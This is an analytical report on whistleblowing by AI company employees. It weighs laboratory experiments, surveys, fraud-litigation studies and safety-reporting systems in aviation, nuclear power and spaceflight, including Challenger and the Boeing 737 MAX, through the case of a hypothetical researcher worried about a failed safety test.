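In an experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, protecting employees who reported their employers increased reporting. It did not improve detection, because prosecutors followed up fewer reports, and employers did not break the law any less. False reports do not seem to fully explain the prosecutors' response. Less productive employees could save their jobs by making false reports, but another version of the experiment protected employees only if the investigation found wrongdoing. False reports then fell sharply, and 76% of reports were true, compared with 71% when there was no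 protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports, compared with 93% without protection, perhaps because they trusted protected employees too little.

Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports in real workplaces, where a false report can damage someone's career. The prosecutors' behaviour is more worrying for AI. A regulator with few technical staff would struggle to tell good reports from bad ones, and if it ignored more reports as more came in, a new whistleblower law could achieve very little.

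Some employers in the experiment also retaliated against their own financial interest. When employees had no protection, employers dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who had reported, although each dismissal lost the employer 10 points of output. They dismissed only 1% of those who had not reported. So Dana can't assume that being good at her job will protect her.

### Rewards and public judgement

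A person who goes public must also consider what strangers will think of her. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, studied this with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They formed firms of one manager and two employees, who solved problems together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law to increase the firm's earnings, which the employees shared. Each violation took a dollar from each of six other participants, who played the public.

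In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, employees had to say in advance whether they would report a manager who broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions, employees who reported received a $5 reward, which left them with a profit. In some sessions, members of the public could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

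| | Neither reward nor faces | Reward only | Faces only | Reward and faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its losses | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its losses | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

The prospect of being judged reduced employees' willingness to report by about 16 percentage points across the sessions where the public did not know about its losses. Employees seem to have expected the public to see them as disloyal. When the public did know, the prospect of being judged made employees more willing to report, but only if there was also a reward.

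Rewards usually helped, except when the public knew about its losses but could not send faces. Butler and colleagues can only speculate about why. Each condition had about 26 employees, so the result from any single condition is weak evidence.

Rewards can even reduce reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He varied whether staff were paid for reporting absences and whether they believed the reports would have consequences. He found that offering money could backfire, because people disliked being paid to harm others. This field experiment involved real colleagues, so it is a useful check on the laboratory results. An AI researcher who would report a dangerous launch without a reward might likewise hesitate if the report would make her rich at her teammates'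 expense.

The public cannot see the harm that worries Dana because it has not happened yet. If she resembles the employees in Butler and colleagues' experiment, the prospect of being named would discourage her, and a channel that kept her name secret would help. She might also be more willing to speak publicly if outsiders already understood why a failed monitor matters.

### What small stakes can and cannot show

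The largest possible lie in Reuben and Stephenson's game was worth $2, while Dana might lose $2 million. These experiments are good evidence that protection, rewards and the power to exclude people can change behaviour, because the researchers assigned the conditions and held the rest of the game constant. But they are poor evidence of how often AI employees would report, so we can't use the 32% rate from a game to estimate how many researchers would speak up about a failed test.

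The error could go in either direction. A larger personal loss should make people more reluctant to report, but a possible catastrophe should make them more willing. The students were also strangers who would leave after an hour or two, whereas Dana would be reporting on people she has worked with for years.

The three laboratory games also removed uncertainty, which is one of the hardest parts of Dana's decision. Players knew for certain what counted as wrongdoing and whether it had occurred. Dana thinks there is a 5% chance that the flaw will lead to disaster, and she has no clear violation to point to. None of the games tested what people do when they are worried but probably wrong.

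### What AI employees say

Surveys can reach people whom the laboratory games leave out. AIWI has developed one with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns people might raise, the channels they know about, how companies evaluate concerns and what stops people from speaking up. AIWI has promised to publish a report on the results but says it will not rank the companies, so respondents have no reason to make their employer look better or worse than it is.

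Any such survey has to be anonymous enough for frightened people to answer and still exclude outsiders. AIWI does not require respondents to name their company, but it recruits through channels where it has some idea of who people are, asks about trivial details that only insiders would know, and removes contradictory answers. It tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors "metadata on survey completion". Such metadata need not identify anyone, but the people most afraid of being traced may notice the inconsistency and not take part, which would make the survey understate fear. The survey could also overstate fear if people with a grievance are more willing to answer.

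AIWI has also interviewed current and former insiders, and reports that many do not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said they were not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". This is a problem when companies keep their policies private, because even asking for the policy can suggest that a complaint is coming. Other insiders suspected that a report would be ineffective or make their working lives harder.

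At least one of the remarks AIWI published also appears in Wilson and colleagues' paper, so the two sources should not count as separate evidence. AIWI campaigns for better whistleblowing systems and chose which remarks to publish. The interviews are good evidence that these worries exist, but not of how common they are.

In a survey published in October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

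Movchan Agency, which ran the survey, is a marketing agency and so benefits from press coverage. The 82% figure means little unless we know how many people answered and how the agency found them. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping websites as well as people who train frontier models. The question also counts someone who once said nothing about an inaccurate product demonstration the same as someone who stayed silent about a model that could help build a weapon. The figure therefore doesn't show what share of frontier AI staff are hiding dangers.

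The answer about equity is still plausible even though OpenAI has withdrawn its threat to cancel vested shares. Employees who lose their jobs normally stop earning new shares, whatever their exit agreements say. This could be a large loss where equity makes up much of an engineer's pay, as at Anthropic.

General workforce surveys usually cover what happened to people who did report. According to Mechtenberg and colleagues, research by Near and Miceli in 1996 found retaliation rates from 6% to 38%. Butler and colleagues cite a 2014 report by the Ethics Resource Center, an American non-profit, which found that the share of whistleblowers facing retaliation had been rising steadily, even among those who reported internally. These findings are old and do not describe AI companies.

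Surveys can find a low rate of retaliation even when many employees have good reason to fear it. Suppose 1,000 employees have a concern, 200 report it and 40 of those suffer retaliation. A survey of those who reported would find a rate of 20%. But the other 800 may have stayed silent because they had harsher managers. If 60% of them would have been punished for reporting, the rate would have been 52% if everyone had reported. An employee who relies on the 20% figure could therefore badly underestimate her own risk. Employees with fair managers may instead overestimate theirs because of famous cases of retaliation.

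### Fear, futility and doubt

People may keep quiet because they fear punishment (a high personal cost c in the disclosure inequality), think nothing will change (a low Δq), or are unsure that they are right (a low p). Surveys often mix these reasons. Movchan Agency's main question already gave a reason for silence, that speaking felt risky, so its 82% cannot show how many people stayed silent for the other two reasons.

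The best experimental evidence concerns fear of retaliation. In one version of Mechtenberg and colleagues' game, replacing a less productive employee brought no gain, so these employees had a good chance of keeping their jobs if they stayed quiet and a poor one if they reported. They reported 48% of real wrongdoing without protection and 95% with it. Reduced fear probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because protection also guaranteed the job of anyone who reported. False reports by the same employees rose from 6% to 61%, and fear of retaliation can't explain why someone would invent a complaint.

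There is less evidence on whether people stay silent because they think reporting is futile. In Reuben and Stephenson's game, and in Butler and colleagues', a report led automatically to a fine, so players had no reason to expect their reports to be ignored. Fiorin's experiment comes closer to testing this, because he varied whether staff believed their reports would have consequences. He concluded that people reported because they shared the government's aim of reducing absence, a motive that depends on somebody acting on the report.

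Doubt is the least studied of the three, and it may matter most in AI safety, where experts looking at the same test can disagree about how dangerous a model is. Doubt is sometimes a good reason to stay silent. Dana would be wrong to alarm the public if her manager is right about the access controls, and legal protection would not help her find out whether he is.

It matters to separate the causes of silence because an employee may have several, and removing one may not be enough. Suppose 42 of 100 silent employees say they fear a blacklist. If 30 of those 42 also believe that nobody would act on their report, abolishing the blacklist would persuade at most 12 to speak. A better survey would ask employees about the last concern they kept to themselves, and whether they would have raised it if nobody could have punished them. It would then ask separately whether they would have raised it if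 someone with the power to delay the launch had promised to read the report, and if a colleague had confirmed the finding. The answers would still be hypothetical, but they could help a company decide whether to focus on protecting staff, giving its safety committee more power or letting more people see the test results.

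## What happened to whistleblowers in other industries

Surveys of AI staff show what they expect to happen if they report a danger. Records from older industries show what did happen to people who reported, with jobs and sometimes millions of dollars at stake. But those people chose to report rather than being assigned to at random, and the records leave out most people whose reports failed or never became public.

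### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

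The ranges reflect missing information. Beri and Baker confirmed retaliation in 17 of 30 cases and could not determine whether it occurred in three others. If none of those three people suffered retaliation, the rate is 57%. If all of them did, it is 67%. The ranges don't account for sampling error, which could move the figure by about 18 percentage points either way with only 30 cases.

The way people get onto such lists could distort the figure even more. Suppose 20% of all whistleblowers suffer retaliation, but those who do are five times as likely to become famous because a dismissal makes a better story. Retaliation would then appear in 56% of the cases on the list. However, someone who lost her job over a report that nobody acted on is unlikely to have a Wikipedia entry, even though she may have fared worse than anyone in the sample.

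Four of the 30 whistleblowers, or 13%, are known to have sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. Beri and Baker think the 13% figure is low mainly because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so it is weak evidence of how many whistleblowers want their names kept secret.

The routes people took are probably more typical. Half of the first reports went outside the organisation, compared with at least 83% of the last ones, so at least a third of the whistleblowers reported internally first and externally last. Beri and Baker cite a 2019 study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips that found the same shift without relying on famous cases. Most people in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. When the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, a long time in AI development.

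### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) used shareholder lawsuits to identify 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, excluding suits that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who had first brought the fraud to light. They credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* in the Enron case, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

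Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13%, auditors about 10% and the SEC 7%. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while a securities regulator has to search for it. The true share for employees may be higher, because some journalists may have had a secret source inside the company.

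These employees' careers seem to have suffered badly. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was public, the person lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities cut back. This often-quoted figure rests on 17 cases, which had very different outcomes. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of ICG, left within a month of forcing the company to reveal its problems and was running another company within a year. Jim Alderson, who exposed Quorum, lost his job and lived in five towns over the next ten years, although he eventually received $70 million.

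In 29% of the cases with a named employee, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal. Dyck and colleagues could not tell whether companies had fired these people for complaining internally or whether the employees had exposed the fraud in revenge for losing their jobs. If some dismissals came before any complaint, the 82% figure overstates retaliation. But it also leaves out the ten cases in which employees hid their identity, probably because they expected to suffer for speaking out.

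Journalists fared much better than whistleblowers after exposing fraud, and a story that ends the source's career can still help the reporter's. Dyck and colleagues followed the careers of 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud. A year later, none had a worse job, compared with 12% of similar journalists at the same publications.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often lets them keep part of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. The healthcare sample was small (seven of 17 cases), but the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. They found no evidence that the job protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds before the Act and 13% afterwards. This is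 weak evidence against legal protection, because only five employee cases came after the Act, and employees may not have known about their new rights or trusted them.

### Lawsuits that paid the whistleblower

*Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports on interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers in 17 fraud cases that drug companies had settled since 2001. Of those interviewed, 22 had worked for the companies. The Justice Department helped identify the cases.

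Eighteen of the 22 insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally, and 12 said their superiors had dismissed the complaint and told them to do as instructed. These internal complaints later made some of the insiders easy to identify. The court keeps a False Claims Act lawsuit secret at first, but the company already knew who had complained. An employee at an AI company who raises a concern with her manager and then sends an anonymous report to a regulator would face the same risk of being identified.

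The cases took nearly five years on average. Most of the insiders helped with the investigation, for example by wearing recording devices at meetings. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, six reported divorce or other family conflict, and at least eight described devastating financial losses. The four outsiders reported no such problems. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry afterwards.

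All 26 received money, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, but most thought it small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Even so, 22 said their actions were important for ethical or other personal reasons. All of them denied joining the lawsuit for the money. Only six had set out to use the reward law, which makes the denial more believable, though it was also the answer that made them look better. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, and learned about the law there.

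*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers a much larger group, including people whose lawsuits failed. It draws on more than 5,000 suits filed under the same Act between 1994 and 2012. The table compares the forms of retaliation in this study with those in the other two.

| | Beri and Baker | Kesselheim and colleagues | Dey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
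| Any retaliation or pressure | 57–67% | 82% | 79% |
| Loss of job | 20–30% | 23% | More than a third |
| Threats or intimidation | 13–23% (death threats only) | 23% | About 10% |
| Demotion | Not given | Not given | About 6% |
| Blacklisting | Not given | 23% | Not given |

The figures in the top row are less consistent than they look. The pressure on drug company insiders includes offers of money or promotion for their silence, which four of them described. Dey and colleagues took their figures from whistleblowers' allegations in lawsuits, and someone suing a company has a reason to describe its conduct harshly. The rates for job loss are easier to compare, and they suggest that most whistleblowers who suffer retaliation do not lose their jobs over it, although milder treatment can still drive them out. Some drug company insiders told Kesselheim and colleagues that their company had changed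 their duties so that they could no longer meet their sales targets, which gave it a pretext for dismissing them.

Dey and colleagues also traced the later careers of 89 whistleblowers through their profiles on a professional networking site. On average, the whistleblowers had a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one at least as good as the old one. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a job at least as good as the one they had lost or left, and 42% worked in a different industry. These figures are probably too favourable, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile on such a site.

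For a larger group of up to 1,168 people, Dey and colleagues used public records to compare each whistleblower with a coworker of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. They could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where the person lived. By this measure, whistleblowers' annual incomes were about 7% to 9% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500. A whistleblower who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would show no loss. They found no meaningful increase in divorce or trouble with the law.

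Against this loss, Dey and colleagues estimate an expected reward of about $140,000, enough to cover $6,500 a year for 21 years. But in an earlier draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of cases ended in a settlement. If the other 70% paid nothing, an average of $140,000 means roughly $470,000 for each whistleblower whose case settled. Someone deciding whether to report would have to be able to bear getting nothing.

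The two studies differ on how much whistleblowing damages a career, partly because their samples were different. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed people from major cases who had spent years helping investigators, some of whom had received enough money to stop working. Dey and colleagues included many people with smaller cases. An AI researcher who publicly accuses a frontier developer might more closely resemble the first group, because the dispute would be prominent and few other companies do the same work.

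### Whether rewards attract bad reports

In the Hamburg game, protecting employees led to many false reports. Dey and colleagues tested whether larger rewards also do this in real life. Between 1994 and 2012, three decisions by US courts of appeals strengthened whistleblowers' financial position, for example by raising the damages or penalties they could claim a share of. Each decision bound only the lower courts in its region, so the researchers could compare those courts with courts elsewhere, before and after the decision.

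The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined about 3% more of them, and about 3% more ended in a settlement. The extra lawsuits seem to have been at least as good as the earlier ones, because more cases settled. The longer investigations are weaker evidence, since they could simply reflect the department's backlog, which was nearly a thousand healthcare cases in 2009.

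Larger rewards also did not reduce the share of whistleblowers who had gone to their employer first. Heese and colleagues put that share at 50% in their earlier draft, well below the 18 of 22 in the drug industry. They found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weak governance, and that these companies were less likely to investigate complaints. Employees who bypassed an internal channel may therefore have been right to distrust it.

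### Reports that stay inside the company

Lawsuits and news stories leave out the concerns that companies settle privately. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million internal reports to more than 1,000 companies listed on American stock markets. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other companies. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment, 16% business integrity and 8% workplace safety. Fewer than 1% concerned accounting, although Congress had required listed companies to have such systems for accounting complaints.

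Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer serious lawsuits and smaller government fines, though a manager might read a rise in reports as a sign of more problems. In an earlier version of the study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), companies that used their reporting systems one standard deviation (a measure of how much companies typically differ) more than others had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Greater use was not associated with more reports to regulators.

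This does not prove that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits, because a company with good managers may both encourage people to report and treat them well enough to avoid being sued. Stubben and Welch found that companies with weaker governance used their systems less, which also fits that explanation. The records omit the reporters' names and own words, so nobody can use them to learn whether these people kept their jobs. Still, the records give a reason not to punish an AI developer for disclosing that it receives many internal reports.

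These records may conflict with the court study. The share of hotline reports about accounting fell after 2010, when Congress introduced the SEC's rewards, so some employees may have gone to the SEC instead of the hotline. Dey and colleagues saw no such shift under the False Claims Act. But accounting reports were always a tiny fraction of the total, and their share could have fallen because people reported more problems of other kinds.

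### What confidentiality agreements had kept quiet

All of these records concern people who spoke up. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr tried to measure what employees had left unsaid because of NDAs. Some American states had passed laws that stopped employers from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct at work. If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, workers in those states should have started to say worse things about their employers once the laws took effect. The economists looked for this change in workers' online reviews.

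The economists compared how reviews changed in states that passed a law with how they changed in states that had not changed their laws, because workers everywhere might have been growing more critical. As an invented example, suppose the share of very negative reviews rises from 20% to 23% in a state with a new law, and from 18% to 19% elsewhere over the same period. One of the first state's three percentage points probably reflects the general trend. The other two are the estimated effect of the law, and so an estimate of how much criticism the agreements had been suppressing.

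This is better evidence about NDAs than a survey that asks people why they stayed silent, because it relies on what they wrote when the rules changed. But it assumes that reviews in both groups of states would have followed the same trend if no law had passed. States may pass such laws when harassment is already in the news and people are becoming more willing to complain about it. Stubben and Welch found that the share of hotline reports about personnel matters peaked in 2017, around the time of #MeToo, which shows how quickly reporting can change without any change in employees' contracts. If attitudes shifted more in the states that passed laws, some of that shift would be mistaken for an effect of the laws.

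Other problems would make the estimate too low. Many workers have no NDA, so a new law would not free them to say more. If half of workers had one, an average rise of two points would mean a rise of four points among those workers. Some people would not hear about the law, or would stay quiet because they still feared their employer. Some employers might treat staff better once they could no longer hide misconduct, which would reduce complaints. The method therefore measures how much more people said because of the laws, which may be much less than what they were holding back.

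More negative reviews also do not necessarily mean more accurate information. Nobody checks whether an anonymous complaint is true, and a worker with a grudge gains the same freedom to speak as one with a legitimate warning.

The main limitation for AI is that these laws let people talk about unlawful treatment at work but still allowed employers to protect trade secrets. A researcher in one of these states could describe harassment by her manager and still be unable to publish the results of a failed safety test. The study makes it more plausible that broad NDAs at AI companies are keeping useful information from the public, but we can't use its estimate to work out how much.

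### How far these records apply to AI

Some of the findings depend on the relationship between employee and employer, so they probably apply in any industry. Managers can dismiss a complaint about an AI model as easily as one about a drug, and the person who complained internally will be the obvious suspect if the story later becomes public. The laboratory voters who kept reporters out of their groups had far less at stake than a company facing a scandal.

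Other findings depend on somebody having broken the law. Fear of liability seems to have been a motive in 35% of the cases that Dyck and colleagues examined for motives, and five of the 26 whistleblowers in the drug cases said they wanted to protect themselves. An AI employee whose company is taking a lawful risk doesn't have that reason to come forward, and she has no equivalent of the Justice Department to investigate her claim and force a settlement. Superiors had told four of the drug company insiders that the conduct was legal, and the government's intervention gave them an answer. If the risk is lawful, Dana and her manager might never resolve their disagreement about it.

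Rewards also depend on the size of the fines. According to Oxford Law Blogs, the SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2010, and settlements based on tips under the False Claims Act exceeded $5.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. But California's frontier AI law caps its fines at $1 million per violation. It does not pay whistleblowers 30% of the fine, but if it did, the largest reward for one violation would be $300,000, or about six months' pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. An income loss of 8.6% would cost the same engineer about $48,000 a year, so the expected reward in the study by Dey and colleagues would cover less than three years of lost income. The 8.6% figure is only a rough guide, since the loss would be much larger if the few frontier developers shared a blacklist.

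AI also has no list of past catastrophes that researchers could work backwards from, the way Dyck and colleagues worked backwards from frauds. Industries such as aviation can learn from frequent smaller failures. If Dana is right that her company's flaw has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there is a 95% chance that it won't cause one even if nobody acts on her warning, and people will then probably remember her as someone who raised a false alarm. The whistleblowers in the drug cases could point to a settlement as proof that they had been right. A future study of AI whistleblowers that included only people with such proof would leave out most of those who gave a justified warning about an unlikely disaster.

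## Safety reporting in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

In some industries a single accident can kill hundreds of people, so nobody wants to wait for one to find out whether a warning was right. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have tried to collect warnings earlier by changing who receives them and how the people who give them are treated. David Robinson cited such industries as an example when he resigned from OpenAI, though their record includes serious failures as well as successes.

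### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

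The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. It asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its power to punish would make people less willing to trust the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators.

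Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 1,000 feet too low, but nobody is hurt. She describes what happened on a form and sends it to NASA. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that other crews might face, such as a confusing chart, they can alert an organisation that can fix it, without naming her. An analyst may phone her for more detail. NASA then removes everything that could identify her, sends back the strip of the form with her name on it, and destroys the original report. The anonymous version may go into a database that the public can search.

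The returned strip carries a time stamp, which gives her proof that she reported. This matters if the FAA learns of her mistake in another way, for example from radar. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if

- she broke the rule inadvertently,
- the FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years, and
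- she reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have noticed it.

The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA promises not to ask for any other report or use it against anyone. An airline can still discipline a pilot, but she is protected from her employer because it should never learn that she reported. The FAA wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

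The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, and mechanics sent 3%. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976, and NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts based on them, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents this prevented. The immunity offered to reporters gives them a reason to report small errors they might otherwise forget, so a rise in reports does not show that flying has become more dangerous.

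Most of these people are describing a slip or a hazard, and few are accusing a manager. The immunity would not help Dana, who has broken no rule.

### How the nuclear regulator handles allegations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs something closer to a whistleblower channel. It accepts allegations of problems at nuclear sites from workers, contractors and the public, and its staff try to establish whether they are true. It received 261 allegations in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, and each typically contained one to three concerns. Over five years it substantiated about 22% of the concerns about reactors and 47% of those about other users of radioactive material. The NRC could not confirm most concerns even though it has inspectors on site, but an unconfirmed concern may still be true.

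Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, was the largest category in 2024. A worker must first give facts suggesting that she raised a safety concern, that the people who punished her knew about it, and that it was at least part of their reason. Of the retaliation concerns at reactors, 41% passed this test. The NRC can then offer mediation with the employer or have its Office of Investigations look into the case. Mediation is quicker, but if the two sides settle, the NRC drops the matter and nobody establishes whether the employer retaliated.

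By 30 April 2025 the NRC had not substantiated any retaliation concern raised in 2024, but it had closed only 26% of those that passed its initial test for investigation. In 83% of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn the concern, possibly because of a new job, exhaustion or fear.

There is no newer figure on how many complaints the NRC upheld. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* records that the office opened 23 retaliation investigations and closed 25, but doesn't give their outcomes. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) reports that earlier editions included data on substantiated allegations, and that the office opened an average of 40 retaliation investigations a year in the four years before the pandemic. The NRC does list the complaints that passed the initial test, plant by plant, in *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY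 Received*. No AI regulator publishes anything similar about developers.

The NRC also expects each plant to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which people feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It calls the opposite a "chilled work environment", and looks for one by comparing the number of allegations from people at each site with the median, allowing for workforce size. In 2024 the median was three allegations. The Saint Lucie plant in Florida had 20, up from four the year before.

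NRC inspectors interviewed twelve workers from engineering, maintenance and other departments at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant. The workers said they felt free to raise concerns, although most were hesitant to use the plant's employee concerns programme. In the operations department, a specialist led interviews with about 75 people and found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers because of how senior managers had behaved. The NRC closed all six retaliation complaints from the plant that year as unsubstantiated. It therefore did not need to prove that managers had punished any particular person to establish that they had deterred operators from raising concerns. A similar power would be useful in AI.

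The NRC treated a high number of allegations as a reason to review a plant, not as proof of a problem. It reviewed the Quad Cities plant in Illinois after 11 allegations, spoke to 179 people there, and judged the environment for raising concerns adequate.

The NRC may soon spend less time on these checks. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that planned and recent changes would cut annual inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245. The cuts would affect problem identification and resolution inspections, the kind in which inspectors interviewed the 12 workers at Saint Lucie. Under an executive order from President Trump, the NRC is also overhauling the programme through which its staff can dissent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).

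### The night before the *Challenger* launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would take place in unusually cold weather. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the rockets' joints, letting hot gas escape. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had warned his managers of a possible catastrophe six months earlier. On the evening of the 27th, in a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far.

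NASA's booster managers objected when Thiokol, which made the boosters for the shuttle Challenger, recommended against launching in cold weather. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the booster joints, and one manager complained that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. The engineers' evidence was also mixed, because gas had leaked past the joints' rubber seals on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, and after about half an hour four of them reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

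The engineers used the correct channel and reached people who could have delayed the launch. They failed because their own managers overruled them and NASA's booster managers did not tell the officials who made the final decision that the engineers had objected. The presidential commission on the disaster thought those officials would probably have waited had they known all the facts.

Better analysis might also have helped. The commission found heat damage to the rings on all four earlier flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or warmer. The engineers had concentrated on the damaged flights, and the pattern is hard to see in those alone. NASA's managers had come to treat its many near misses as evidence that the joints could tolerate some damage.

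Morton Thiokol moved its engineer Allan McDonald to a lesser job after he told the commission investigating the Challenger accident about the teleconference held the night before launch. The company restored him only after members of Congress objected. By then, NASA had run a confidential channel for reporting aviation safety concerns for nearly ten years. It set up one for its own staff and contractors in 1987.

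### Warnings inside Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A Boeing engineer had asked colleagues in 2015 whether the failure of one sensor could set MCAS off, but Boeing kept the design. It assumed that pilots would react within seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react and considered the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

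The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the aircraft to Boeing employees, who were supposed to act on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the aircraft, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and asked him to pause production. They met, but production continued. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. Official investigators mainly blamed the design of MCAS, along with failures in training and maintenance, so a pause at the factory might not have prevented either accident.

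External safeguards also failed. After the first crash, pilots complained about the 737 MAX through ASRS, and one called the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". NASA states that ASRS has no authority to correct problems itself. FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready.

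### Which of these conditions AI has

Aviation and nuclear power rely on regulators with technical staff. At Saint Lucie, the NRC could send a specialist to question a whole department. The European Union's AI Office has specialists and some power over developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has people who can test a frontier model, but it cannot order a company to delay one. California's Attorney General can fine a developer but would struggle to repeat Dana's experiment. The 737 MAX shows that expertise is not enough if the regulator depends on the company for information or will not act on its own analysis.

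**Agreed standards** let a regulator decide whether an allegation is true without first settling how much risk is acceptable. For example, a nuclear regulator can check whether a reactor operator followed the required procedure. AI developers largely write their own safety frameworks, and no standard specifies how many of 100 attempts to disable a log a monitor must catch. But even in an industry with many rules, the *Challenger* engineers were in Dana's position because the rules did not cover the danger they had found.

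AI developers probably have many near misses, including failed tests like Dana's, but no shared system for collecting them. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but not most results from staged tests. Near-miss reports may also be less useful in AI than in aviation, because a developer may replace a model within months, while the mountain near Dulles remains a hazard. Reports about how people behaved, such as a manager ignoring a failed test, would stay relevant for longer.

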